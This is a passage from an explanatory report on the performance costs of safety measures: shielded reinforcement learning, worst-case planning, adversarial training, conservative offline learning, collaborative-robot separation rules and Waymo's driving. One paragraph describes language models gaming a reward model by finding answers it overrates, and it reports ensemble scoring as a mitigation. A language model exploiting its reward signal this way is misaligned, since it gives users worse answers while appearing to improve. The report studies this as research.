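Partial observation has a similar effect. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) built shields for agents that cannot see their whole environment. The shield tracks every state the agent might be in and allows an action only if it is safe in all of them. In a task called Evade, the agent has to reach an exit before a faster robot catches it. The agent can scan the whole grid instead of moving, which narrows down the possible states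 and may make more actions available, but uses up a step.

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an agent loses when the probabilities of events are unknown. Its shield starts with information about which events are possible and estimates a range for each probability as the agent explores. If an action's estimated probability of leading to harm ranges from 10% to 30%, and the limit is 20%, the cautious version of the shield blocks the action.

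In the Gravity task, the agent earns reward at checkpoints near a gravity well that may drag it in. The results are averages over 100 training runs.

| Agent | Reward | Unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Shield with the exact model | 19.86 | 4.5% |
| Shield with a learned model | 8.27 | about 4% |

The first drop, of about 10 points, was probably mostly unavoidable, since the unshielded agent earned its reward by crashing in nearly every episode. The second drop, of almost 12 points, came with hardly any extra safety. Part of the problem is that an agent cannot gather data on actions the shield blocks, so the estimates for those actions stay rough and the shield keeps blocking them. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield when it explores at random, on 5% of its steps, which makes training less safe.

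Updating the shield every 1,500 episodes instead of every 1,000 recovered some of the lost reward, raising it to 11.02, with slightly fewer unsafe episodes.

The shield's lookahead, the number of future steps over which it calculates risk, mattered even more. With a lookahead of 6 steps, the agent earned a reward of 24.61, but 47.1% of its episodes were unsafe. With 200 steps, it earned only 1.24, and 1.5% were unsafe. In another task, the agent chose between a safe road and a riskier one that offered more reward, each 100 steps long. Shields that looked 75 steps ahead or fewer left the agent with a reward of 9.57 and a 40.1% chance of harm. At 100 steps, the reward fell to 5.12 and the harm disappeared, so the shorter lookaheads had preserved more reward only because they failed to prevent the harm.

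### Which way of intervening costs least

Krasowski and colleagues compared masking, replacement and projection on a simulated drone that has to hover in place despite disturbances. They used the same set of safe states for all three and trained each agent ten times. The table gives the final rewards for three of their five learning set-ups. A reward closer to zero is better. TD3 is another standard learning algorithm.

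| Learning algorithm | No shield | Masking | Replacement | Projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | −0.90 | −0.16 | −0.19 | −0.25 |
| PPO, any action within a range | −0.86 | −0.43 | −0.39 | −0.31 |
| PPO, fixed list of actions | −0.11 | −0.25 | −0.13 | −0.34 |

None of the shielded agents broke the safety rule, and replacement earned the most on average across the five set-ups. The first two rows overstate the benefit of shields, because the unshielded agents there failed at the task altogether, with violation rates of about 95%. In the last row, the unshielded agent learned to hover and finished with no violations. All three shields lowered the reward there, though replacement did so by only 0.02. Replacement matched the unshielded agent when Krasowski and colleagues also penalised the agent each time the shield intervened.

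Projection moves an unsafe action only just inside the safe limit, so the agent starts its next step near the edge of the safe region, where few actions are safe. Several unsafe proposals in a row can leave it with hardly any choice. When the agent could choose any action within a range, masking excluded some safe actions because it could only handle those that formed a box around the middle of the range.

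### Why shielded agents often learn faster

Early in training, an agent acts more or less at random, so in a dangerous environment its episodes soon end in failure. Carr and colleagues studied this in six small grid worlds where reward is rare. In Obstacle, a maze of traps, an agent moving at random without a shield crashed after about 12 steps on average. With a shield it could not crash and reached the exit after about 47 steps, so it found the reward far more often and had more to learn from. In Avoid, where the agent has to get past patrolling robots, the unshielded agent learned to stay in a corner and earned about −100, while the best possible reward was 991.

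The shield made little difference in Evade. It seldom blocked actions, and those it blocked would rarely have led to a collision. An agent moving at random reached the exit only 8% of the time with the shield, compared with about 1% without it.

Alshiekh and colleagues sped up learning another way, by letting the agent submit three actions in order of preference. The shield carries out the first safe one, and the agent learns from the rejected actions as well as the one it took, up to four actions per step. In the larger of their two grid worlds, only an agent trained this way found the best route. Shielded agents also learned faster in a driving simulation and in the water tank, although the unshielded tank controllers eventually became just as good. In the video game Seaquest, the shield enforced its rules without changing the agent's performance.

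Like any constraint, a shield cannot raise the best possible reward, but these experiments suggest it can reduce the method cost by helping the agent learn more in the same training time. This gain sometimes exceeds the loss from the blocked actions.

Oh and colleagues trained a simulated car on two Safety-Gymnasium tasks. One of their shields simulates each proposed action followed by an emergency manoeuvre, and allows the action if the car could still stop safely. It prevented every violation during training. The shielded agent earned as much reward as the unshielded one when driving to a goal, and more when driving in circles. The circle lay inside the walls, so the agent didn't have to choose between circling fast and staying safe, as it does on the hardest level of Point Circle. The comparison was also imperfect because the unshielded agent's episodes ended at the first violation, which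 cut off its reward and gave it a reason to be careful too.

### Do agents come to depend on the shield?

An agent may not learn to avoid unsafe actions if it never suffers their consequences. Replacing an unsafe action with a safe one can even encourage unsafe proposals, if the agent receives the safe action's reward for proposing the unsafe one. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the shield then has to stay on after training.

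Carr and colleagues trained agents behind a shield for 1,000 episodes, then either switched it off at once or gradually reduced the probability of applying it. The table gives the average number of violations across the six grid worlds, counting at most one per episode.

| Training | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield always on | 0 | 0 |
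| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield switched off gradually | 27 | 5 |

The agents depended on the shield, since switching it off suddenly led to hundreds of violations. But after training they committed about half as many violations as agents that had never had a shield, so the early protection had not made them more dangerous. Phasing the shield out removed nearly all of the dependence, probably because the agents received a few penalties at a time while the shield still caught most of their mistakes.

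Five violations may still be too many if each could kill someone. Keeping the shield on avoids them but requires a safety check at every step. An agent that has learned to rely on the shield may also do little to avoid unsafe actions itself, which is dangerous if a faulty sensor gives the shield the wrong state.

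## What does it cost to plan for the worst case or to avoid risk?

A shield checks one action at a time. Designers can also build caution into the choice of a whole plan, or into training. A worst-case method chooses whatever does best under the worst conditions considered possible, and a risk-averse method gives bad outcomes more weight than a plain average would. Both usually lower average performance because they prepare for conditions that rarely occur, but on some tasks a cautious system does far better than its baseline.

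### A choice between two routes

Suppose a warehouse robot can take a short route through a busy loading area or a long route around it. On the short route it makes 100 deliveries on 90% of days, 50 on the 9% of days when the area is congested, and none on the 1% of days when it gets stuck. On the long route it makes 70 every day.

Worst-case optimisation chooses the action a that solves

maximise over a: min over u in U of R(a, u)

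Here U is the set of conditions considered possible and R is the reward. The formula doesn't include the probability of each condition, so a disaster that happens once a century counts as much as one that happens every week.

Conditional value at risk is the average of the worst outcomes, and the designer chooses what share of outcomes to include. On the short route, the worst 10% of days is made up of 1% with no deliveries and 9% with 50. The conditional value at risk at 10% is therefore (9 × 50 + 1 × 0) / 10 = 45 deliveries.

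| Rule | Short route | Long route | Choice | Average deliveries given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 94.5 | 70 | short | 0 |
| Worst 20% of days | 72.5 | 70 | short | 0 |
| Worst 10% of days | 45 | 70 | long | 24.5 |
| Worst case | 0 | 70 | long | 24.5 |

A robot that avoids the bad days makes 24.5 fewer deliveries a day on average, a 26% reduction. If congestion and breakdowns were ten times rarer, the worst 10% of days on the short route would average 94.5 deliveries, and the risk-averse robot would take that route. The robot that plans for the worst case would still take the long route, and would average 29.5 fewer deliveries a day than on the short one.

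The two rules are closely related, because conditional value at risk at 10% equals the worst average an adversary could cause by making any outcome up to ten times as likely. In the example, the adversary would raise the chance of getting stuck from 1% to 10% and the chance of congestion from 9% to 90%, which again gives 45. The rule gives the plain mean at a share of 100% and approaches the worst case as the share shrinks towards zero.

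### The price of robustness

Bertsimas and Sim (2004), in *The Price of Robustness*, proposed another way to choose a level of caution between these extremes. Their method limits how many things can go wrong at once. One of their examples is a cargo problem with 200 items, each with a value and an estimated weight. The planner wants the most valuable load that weighs no more than 4,000 units, but any item may be up to 10% heavier or lighter than estimated. The plan has to satisfy

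estimated weight of the load + the Γ largest possible excesses ≤ 4,000

Γ (gamma) is the number of items that may be at their maximum weight at once. At 0, the planner assumes that every weight estimate is correct, and at 200 it assumes that every item is 10% overweight.

| Γ | Value of the best load | Value lost | Chance of exceeding the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5,592 | – | about half |
| 36.8 | 5,506 | 1.54% | at most 0.57% |
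| 200 | 5,283 | 5.5% | none |

The middle setting gave nearly all of the protection for less than a third of the full loss in performance. Some items will be lighter than expected and offset the heavy ones, so a load in which every item is overweight is extremely unlikely. This assumes the errors are independent. If one faulty scale had weighed all the items, they could all easily be overweight, and the middle setting would give much less protection than the table suggests.

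### When every state is at its worst

An agent that acts over many steps has more opportunities to be too cautious. In a robust Markov decision process, the designer knows only that the transition probabilities lie within some set, and the agent looks for the policy that earns the most reward under the worst probabilities in that set.

Most methods assume that the set is rectangular. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, defines this to mean that an imagined adversary can choose the probabilities in each state independently of those in the others. In the simplest version, the value v(s) of being in state s then satisfies

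v(s) = max over a, min over P in P(s, a) of Σ P(s′) [ r + γ v(s′) ]

P(s, a) is the set of possible probabilities for the next state, s′, after action a in state s. A computer can solve this equation one state at a time, repeating the calculation until the values settle. Without an assumption of this kind the problem is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm solves every large case quickly.

The rectangular assumption makes calculation easier, but it can make a planner prepare for conditions that cannot occur. Suppose a drone that flies at 50 kilometres an hour in still air has to reach a customer 10 kilometres away and return. A steady wind of 10 kilometres an hour blows along the route, but its direction is unknown. One leg will take 15 minutes against the wind and the other 10 minutes with it, so the trip takes 25 minutes whichever way the wind blows. A rectangular model lets the wind blow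 against the drone on both legs, so the planner sets aside enough battery for 30 minutes and rules out some trips that the drone could make safely. The extra five minutes are a margin cost with no safety benefit, because a steady wind cannot blow against the drone both ways.

The choice of uncertainty model can substantially change how good a plan appears. *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), an earlier paper with almost the same title as Grand-Clément's notes, calculated the worst-case reward of one ordinary plan under two kinds of uncertainty. When a few shared factors linked the states, the worst-case reward was 50.26, 41.74 and 35.63 in three settings. When each state could vary independently, it was 9–12% lower, at 45.75, 37.37 and 31.51.

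Mannor, Mebel and Xu (2012), in *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, applied the idea of a limited number of failures to these problems. Their agent assumes that conditions will depart from normal at most D times. They prove a bound on how many departures to expect when departures are independent. For example, if each of 100 days has a 5% chance of a departure, the probability of at most 13 departures is at least 99%, whereas a fully cautious agent prepares for 100.

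Limiting the number of departures makes the problem hard again if the adversary must decide in advance which states to disturb. Mannor and colleagues avoid this by letting the adversary decide at each step and letting the agent observe each departure. The agent can then count how many remain, and a computer can find the best plan by working backwards from the last step.

They tested this on a simulated shop that buys an item for 5 and sells it for 50. About 10 customers come on a normal day and 20 on a rush day. Storing n items costs 2n² a day, and turning away n customers costs 7n². Ignoring smaller variations in demand, the best stock is 18 items if the shop expects a rush every day and 10 if it never expects one. The extra eight items add 448 a day in storage costs. On a rush day they bring in 360 in profit and save 672 in penalties, so they are worth stocking only if rushes come on more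 than about 43% of days.

In 100,000 simulated runs for each of three rush probabilities, planning for no rushes and planning for one every day both did worse than planning for a realistic number. When D, the number of rushes planned for, was close to the expected number, the shop earned about as much as one that knew the true probability. Worst-case planning therefore costs little if the planner knows roughly how often things go wrong.

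### Accuracy lost to adversarial training

Image classifiers provide some of the longest-running measurements of what worst-case training costs. An adversarial input is an image that someone has altered very slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer. The changes are often too small for a person to notice. Adversarial training teaches a classifier to resist them by solving

minimise the average over images of: max over changes δ, with |δ| ≤ ε, of the error on (image + δ)

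For each training image, the computer searches for the small change δ that increases the error most, and then adjusts the classifier to get the altered image right. The change can be no larger than ε.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests classifiers against a standard collection of attacks. Its best-known ranking uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, and lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255. The leader below ranked first in April 2026. The 2018 model is by Aleksander Mądry and colleagues, and much of the later work follows their training method.

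| Classifier | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| Adversarial training, 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Adversarial training, current leader | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2018 classifier was 7.64 points less accurate on ordinary images than the undefended one, and its error rate was about two and a half times as high. For the current leader, the difference is 1.10 points, after years of work with larger networks and more training images.

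However, the leader uses a much bigger network than the undefended classifier and trained on 300 million additional synthetic images, so the two are not closely matched. A fairer comparison uses a defended classifier with the same network design as the undefended one. It scored 67.31% under attack and 92.44% on ordinary images, 2.34 points below the undefended classifier. The true loss may be larger, because the defended classifier trained on 20 million synthetic images that might have made the undefended one more accurate too.

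Two of the higher-ranked entries are more accurate on ordinary images than the undefended classifier. One scored 95.19% on ordinary images and 69.71% under attack. Both combine several networks, including a defended one, which gives them an advantage over the single small network in the table. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories, RobustBench's leading entry scored 75.22% on ordinary images and 42.66% under attack.

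A small loss of accuracy can mean that a defence doesn't work, just as the learning agents kept their reward by ignoring a cost budget. One defended classifier on the CIFAR-10 list kept 93.79% accuracy on ordinary images but got only 0.26% right under attack. A small network at the other extreme got only 44.73% of ordinary images right, and 32.64% under attack. Its developers can prove mathematically that it gets at least 32.24% right under attack, which is almost all of the measured figure.

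### Is the loss of accuracy unavoidable?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) that some of this loss may be inherent. They constructed a simple task in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) give a version with numbers.

The task is to decide whether an input belongs to class +1 or class −1. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the correct class 90% of the time and the opposite class otherwise. It also has d weak features, each equal to the correct class times 10/√d plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. With d = 10,000, the multiplier 10/√d is only 0.1, so the sign of a single weak feature matches the correct class about 54% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 weak features keeps the multiplier at 0.1 but reduces the standard deviation of the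 noise to 0.01, so a classifier that uses the average is almost never wrong.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.2 can move each weak feature from +0.1 to −0.1. The weak features then look as if they came from the other class, and the classifier that averages them is almost always wrong. The strong feature only moves from 1 to 0.8, so a classifier that uses only that feature is right 90% of the time with or without the attack. Choosing the robust classifier therefore lowers accuracy by 10 points when there is no attack.

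No classifier can avoid this trade-off. On ordinary inputs, the strong and weak features disagree 10% of the time, and the weak ones are nearly always right. A classifier with 99% accuracy can therefore follow the strong feature in at most a tenth of these disagreements. Under attack, the features disagree 90% of the time and the strong one is right. The classifier still follows it in at most a tenth of the disagreements, so its accuracy falls to 9% or less.

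The loss in this example is unavoidable, but only because the attacker can make one class look like the other. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) examined whether this is possible in four standard image datasets. In all four, images from different classes were much further apart than attackers usually move an image. Suppose every image is at least 2r away from any image of another class, and the attacker can move an image by less than r. The altered image is still closer to its own class than to any other, so a classifier that picked the nearest class would be right on both ordinary and altered images.

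This is a good reply to the claim that the trade-off is unavoidable on these datasets, although distances between the images in a collection do not guarantee the same separation for every new photograph. It is much less helpful for building such a classifier, because the nearest-class rule needs to know every image that could belong to each class, and a developer has only a sample. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) finds that this limitation makes it hard to train robust classifiers that also work on new images, and that the amount of training data matters a great deal. So most of the accuracy lost on the standard datasets probably comes from current methods. Tsipras and colleagues' argument remains relevant to tasks where the useful evidence is weak enough for an attacker to reverse.

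### When caution raises performance

Caution most clearly helps agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try actions themselves. The agent estimates the value of each action, meaning the total reward it expects to follow. These estimates are fairly reliable for actions that appear in the recordings, but may be far too high or far too low for others. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will therefore tend to pick one whose estimate is too high.

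Suppose a recorded action is worth 12 points and the agent estimates this correctly. An unrecorded action is worth 5, but the agent estimates it at 15 and chooses it. An agent that subtracted 5 from its estimate of every unrecorded action would value this one at 10, choose the recorded action and earn 7 more points. But if the unrecorded action really were worth 15, the cautious agent would earn 3 fewer points.

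Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built this pessimism into training. Their agent learns its value estimates Q by minimising

α ( average Q of the actions the agent prefers − average Q of the recorded actions ) + ½ × average squared prediction error

The first part lowers the estimates for actions that the agent rates highly but that do not appear in the recordings, and α sets how strongly. For simulated robots, Kumar and colleagues added this to a standard algorithm called SAC in about 20 lines of code. SAC is therefore nearly a matched baseline, though they also slowed one part of the training. On their scale, random behaviour scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

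| Robot and source of the recordings | SAC | With pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-skilled agent | 0.8 | 58.0 |
| Walker, medium-skilled agent and expert | 1.9 | 98.7 |
| Cheetah, random behaviour | 30.5 | 35.4 |
| Hopper, random behaviour | 11.3 | 10.8 |

The pessimistic agent scored higher on 17 of the 18 tasks of this kind. The gains were small when the recordings came from random behaviour, probably because random behaviour includes many different actions, so fewer go unrecorded. Where the gains were large, much of the difference came from how badly SAC did. On the hopper's expert recordings, SAC scored 0.7 and the pessimistic agent 109.9, but an agent that only copied the recordings scored 109.0.

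Language models can exploit overestimates in a similar way. Developers often train them with a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer. If training continues long enough, the language model may find answers that the reward model overrates, and real quality falls while the predicted score keeps rising. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained several reward models and tried scoring each answer by the lowest of their ratings. An answer then scores well only if every reward model rates it highly, which is less likely when the high rating is a mistake. They used a larger reward model in place of human judges.

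When the system generated many answers and kept the highest-scoring one, pessimistic scoring almost eliminated the decline and improved the quality of the chosen answers by up to 70%. It also did better than a single reward model when Coste and colleagues used reinforcement learning. But the large model is a stand-in for people, so the experiment doesn't show how much human readers would notice.

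Caution improves performance when a system would otherwise act on estimates that are too high and that it cannot correct through experience. If the estimates are already accurate for the test conditions, caution can only lower performance. The warehouse robot has an accurate estimate of how often the loading area is blocked, and an ordinary classifier is already good at classifying ordinary photographs, so there is no overestimate to correct in either case.

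Kumar and colleagues' Atari experiments support this explanation because they varied the amount of data. They added pessimism to the QR-DQN algorithm, which is also the baseline.

| Game | 1% of the recordings: baseline | 1%: with pessimism | 10% of the recordings: baseline | 10%: with pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | 383.6 | 14,012.0 | 7,091.3 | 13,855.6 |
| Breakout | 7.9 | 61.1 | 151.2 | 269.3 |
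| Asterix | 166.3 | 592.4 | 189.2 | 156.3 |

With ten times as much data, the pessimistic agent's advantage on Q*bert shrank from a factor of 37 to a factor of 2, and its advantage on Asterix became a 17% disadvantage. On Seaquest, however, the advantage was modest with either amount of data. Kumar and colleagues' theory also predicts that an agent needs less pessimism as its data grows.

Even where pessimism helps, too much of it lowers the reward earned. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) presents a milder version of Kumar and colleagues' method. This version bases its estimates partly on the rewards recorded over several steps, so it relies less on guesses about unrecorded actions and works with a smaller penalty. Across 15 tasks with simulated walking and running robots, its scores totaled 1,252.1, compared with 1,010.2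 for the original method and 744.1 for copying the recordings. The original was also much more sensitive to the choice of α. But on one of the six maze tasks, the original scored 84.0 and the milder version 68.6.

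## How much slower do robots and self-driving cars work under safety rules?

When machines move among people, the main drawback of safety rules is lost time. A factory robot slows down when a worker comes near, and a self-driving car may wait at a junction where a human driver would go. Time is easier to interpret than an agent's reward, but few studies run the same machine with and without the rules.

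### Force limits and separation monitoring

Most industrial robots work behind fences, but collaborative robots share their workspace with people. Since 2016, a technical specification called ISO/TS 15066 has set detailed rules for them. The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, has incorporated the specification's content, according to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company. Two of the rules slow robots down the most.

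Power and force limiting lets a moving robot touch a person, but only with a force and pressure that people can tolerate. This amounts to a speed limit. If the body part behaves like a spring, the peak force in a collision is roughly

F = v √(k m)

where v is the robot's speed, k the stiffness of the body part and m the moving mass. Suppose k is 25,000 newtons per metre, m is 10 kilograms and the force limit is 250 newtons. The robot may then move at 0.5 metres per second at most. Halving its mass would only raise that to 0.7.

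According to *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, factories typically set a robot to one constant speed that is safe for the worst collision possible at the workstation. The robot therefore moves slowly all day, even if a collision with someone's head is possible only a few times a day.

Speed and separation monitoring instead aims to stop the robot before anyone can touch it. Sensors measure the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows or stops as that distance shrinks. It resembles the shield that limited a robot's speed near a wall, except that a person can also walk towards the robot. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives the specification's formula for the minimum distance:

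S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The example below assumes that the person walks at 1.6 metres per second and the robot moves towards them at 1 metre per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the robot then brakes steadily to a stop in 0.3 seconds.

| Term | What it allows for | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | the person's movement until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
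| S_r | the robot's movement before it brakes | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| S_s | the robot's movement while it brakes | ½ × 1 × 0.3 | 0.15 |
| C | how far a hand can reach in before the sensor detects it | assumed | 0.20 |
| Z_d | error in the person's measured position | assumed | 0.10 |
| Z_r | error in the robot's own position | about 0.1 millimetres | 0.00 |
| S_p | total | | 1.19 |

The figure for the robot's own position error is the typical one in *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance*, which treats it as negligible.

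More than half of the distance allows for the person walking straight at the robot. Most workers near a robot stand at a bench, so this part is usually extra margin. The sensor's error accounts for only 8% of the distance, and halving it would save 5 centimetres. The reaction time of a tenth of a second accounts for 22%, because the person and the robot both keep moving during it, and halving it would save 13 centimetres.

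A faster robot needs more room. With the same brakes, the robot in the example needs 2.22 metres at 2 metres per second and 0.79 metres at 0.5 metres per second.

### Output lost in factories

Whether a fast robot with a large zone gets more done than a slow robot with a small one depends on how often people walk into each zone. Suppose a job takes the fast robot 60 seconds and the slow robot 80, and a robot stops and loses 10 seconds each time someone enters its zone. If people enter the large zone three times per job and never enter the small one, the fast robot takes 90 seconds, which is longer than the slow robot takes. If they enter the large zone only once, the fast robot takes 70 seconds and finishes sooner than the slow one.

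Engineers usually don't know how many people will walk past a robot when they install it, so they size its protective zone for the worst case. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) installed a camera at two working factory cells and recorded where people walked over several shifts. A program then replayed the recordings against each permissible zone, counted the stops that zone would have caused, and weighed them against the time lost by moving the robot more slowly.

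For one cell, the program recommended reducing the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres, which still met the separation requirement. Output across the two cells rose by an average of 9% during the test. The factories had therefore probably been losing some output because of a badly chosen zone, not the safety rule itself. But the test covered only two cells, and the paper describes no control cells, so other changes during the test may have contributed to the increase.

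A robot can save more time if its safety zone changes as it moves. In *Enhancing fluency and productivity in human-robot collaboration*, Scalera, Giusti and colleagues (2022) continuously recalculated the zone from the robot's motion and the limits of its motors. Bajrami and colleagues report that this cut total task time by up to 60.8% compared with a fixed zone, and by up to 26.5% compared with a similar adaptive method.

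These are maximum savings, and they assume that the robot always knows exactly where the person is. In a factory, equipment can block the sensors' view of people, so the savings would probably be smaller. *An experimental evaluation of robot-stopping approaches for improving fluency in collaborative robotics* (Scalera, Lozer and Gasparetto, 2024) later tested a real robot arm with 27 volunteers, who repeatedly walked into its workspace while it worked. Continuously adapted zones made the collaboration significantly more fluent than the other stopping methods did.

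None of these comparisons includes a robot that ignores people, so they show how much time a better zone recovers but not the total time lost to the rule. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, come closer to measuring the total. They work for Neuromeka, which built the system, and the figures are the company's own. Their two-armed robot inserted and soldered the cables of electric motors on a live production line with no fence. It slowed down when someone entered an outer zone and stopped when they entered an inner one.

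Without safety pauses and slowdowns, the robot took 159 seconds per motor. With them, it made 108 motors in about 5 hours and 10 minutes, or one every 172 seconds, about 8% longer. Some of the extra time went to an operator loading parts or removing finished motors about every 12 to 15 minutes, so the safety rules alone added less than 8% to the time per motor.

Even a loss of 8% can matter when the alternative is a human worker. Experienced workers averaged 141 seconds per motor, or about 169 seconds counting the 10 minutes they rest every hour. The robot's pauses make it about as fast as the workers, when it would otherwise be slightly faster.

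Some avoidable performance losses persist because correcting them is inconvenient. Bajrami and colleagues cite a survey of German companies that install robots, in which 75% said that safety standards limit the performance of collaborative robots, but only 32% thought it worthwhile to use safety data to reassess a robot already in operation. Bajrami and colleagues could not find a third company to test their own system, partly because any change to an approved safety zone requires a new risk assessment. They suggest using traffic data to choose the zone before the robot starts work, when there is no approved design to change.

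### The freezing robot problem

In a crowd, a cautious robot may stop moving altogether. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause called this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010). A typical planner predicts where each person might go and looks for a path that avoids all those places. The further ahead it predicts, the more places it has to avoid, so it may find no clear path.

A person walking down the middle of a 4-metre-wide corridor at 1.4 metres per second could be anywhere within 2.8 metres two seconds later, if they could turn in any direction. That covers the full width of the corridor, so a planner that allows for every possibility has no safe path past even one person. This is the same kind of excessive caution as planning for a wind that blows against a drone in both directions.

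Better predictions would help in the corridor, but they don't solve the problem in a dense crowd. Even if the planner knew exactly where everyone would walk if the robot were not there, the gaps between them might all be too narrow for the robot. People get through such crowds because others make room for them. As *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains, a robot whose planner doesn't account for this cooperation will take a highly evasive route even with perfect predictions of each person's path.

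Trautman and Krause therefore predicted the paths of the robot and the people together. Their method, interacting Gaussian processes, begins with a range of plausible smooth paths for each of them. It then scores each combination of paths:

probability of a combination ∝ (product of the probabilities of the separate paths) × (penalty for near-collisions)

The penalty is close to 1 when everyone stays well apart and close to 0 when two paths nearly meet. In the most probable combinations, therefore, the robot and the people each give way a little. The robot follows its own path from one of these combinations.

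*Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman et al., 2015) later tested this with a real robot over 488 runs. At densities approaching 0.8 people per square metre, the best version of the method performed about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. A planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Modelling cooperation therefore made the robot both safer and more useful. The planner without this model had a method cost, because its extra caution did not make it safer.

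A robot can also avoid freezing by predicting where it might get stuck or obstruct people and steering around that area early. When Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Frozone*, it reduced freezing by more than 80% and raised the success rate by up to 50% in difficult scenarios. *Target Reaching Behaviour for Unfreezing the Robot* (2020) describes a robot that used speech, gestures and touch to ask people to move, which is useful when they are standing still and have no reason to make room.

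Relying on people to make room for a robot is risky because sometimes they will not. Self-driving cars have the same problem in heavy traffic, where mistakes are more dangerous.

### How long self-driving trips take

The clearest comparison of trip times is a *Forbes* test, which Driving Vision News reported in *Self-Driving Waymos Cost More, Take Twice as Long* (November 2024). The test compared 50 Waymo rides in Los Angeles with the same trips on Uber and Lyft. Waymo is a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Landymore's *Study Finds Self-Driving Waymos Are More Expensive Than Taxis* gives the averages.

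| | Waymo | Uber or Lyft |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for pickup | 7.2 minutes | 3.4 minutes |
| Trip | 34.0 minutes | 15.3 minutes |
| Total | 41.2 minutes | 18.7 minutes |

These are the times the services quoted at booking, not times measured on the road. The difference arose partly because Waymo's cars did not use freeways then, so many trips took a longer or slower route. Landymore adds that the cars generally drive conservatively and keep to speed limits. A human driver who speeds is not a fair baseline, because a car that obeys the law is supposed to be slower.

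The route probably mattered more than the driving style. In November 2025, Waymo began offering freeway trips to some riders in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles, and said they would shorten rides by up to 50% (*Taking riders further, safely with freeways*, 2025). A *Business Insider* test ride took roughly 10 minutes by freeway instead of 27 on city streets (Hoodline, 2025). If freeways halved the average trip in the *Forbes* test, it would take 17 minutes, less than two minutes longer than the human-driven trip. This is optimistic, because 50% is the company's upper figure and not every trip can use a freeway.

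The longer wait for pickup has little to do with careful driving. Obi, an app that compares ride prices, collected nearly 95,000 quotes in the Bay Area between late November 2025 and the start of January 2026. Molla reports that waits averaged about three to six minutes for Waymo, Uber and Lyft, and nearly 16 minutes for Tesla. Tesla's cars still had a person on board, but according to Axios' *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times* (2026), Tesla had only about 156 cars, compared with roughly 1,000 for Waymo. Obi did not compare trip times.

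### Crash rates

Slower trips may be worth it if they are much safer. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research organisation funded by US insurers, compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers in the same four cities. The comparison covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Until the federal rules changed in 2025, companies had to report minor scrapes that most people would never mention, so the researchers read the crash reports and kept only the 64 crashes that a person would typically report to the police.

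Per mile, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. They had 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin they had 4% more, but the sample there was small.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out two problems with the comparison. Waymo's cars stayed off freeways during the study, while 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happen there. Waymo's cars also often drive empty, so fewer people can be injured in a crash. Empty driving affects the 81% injury figure much more than the 68% overall crash figure, so the 68% is more reliable.

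The study does not show how much of this safety came from cautious driving. A computer is never drunk or tired, an advantage it would keep even if it drove less cautiously.

### What happened when Waymo's cars became more assertive

Waymo has since made its cars less cautious. SFist (2025) reported in June that they had begun to roll forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian had almost finished crossing. By December, Chris Ludwick, a senior director at Waymo, was saying that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He told the *Wall Street Journal*'s Katherine Bindley that this was necessary for expanding in San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic.

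One of Ludwick's examples is a delivery truck stopped in the road. The law forbids both crossing a double yellow line and obstructing traffic. Waymo's cars now cross the line to get past, as most people would. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, also interviewed a regular rider who was once stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car. She used to avoid taking Waymos downtown and now takes them there without hesitation, though she says they sometimes pass uncomfortably close to other cars.

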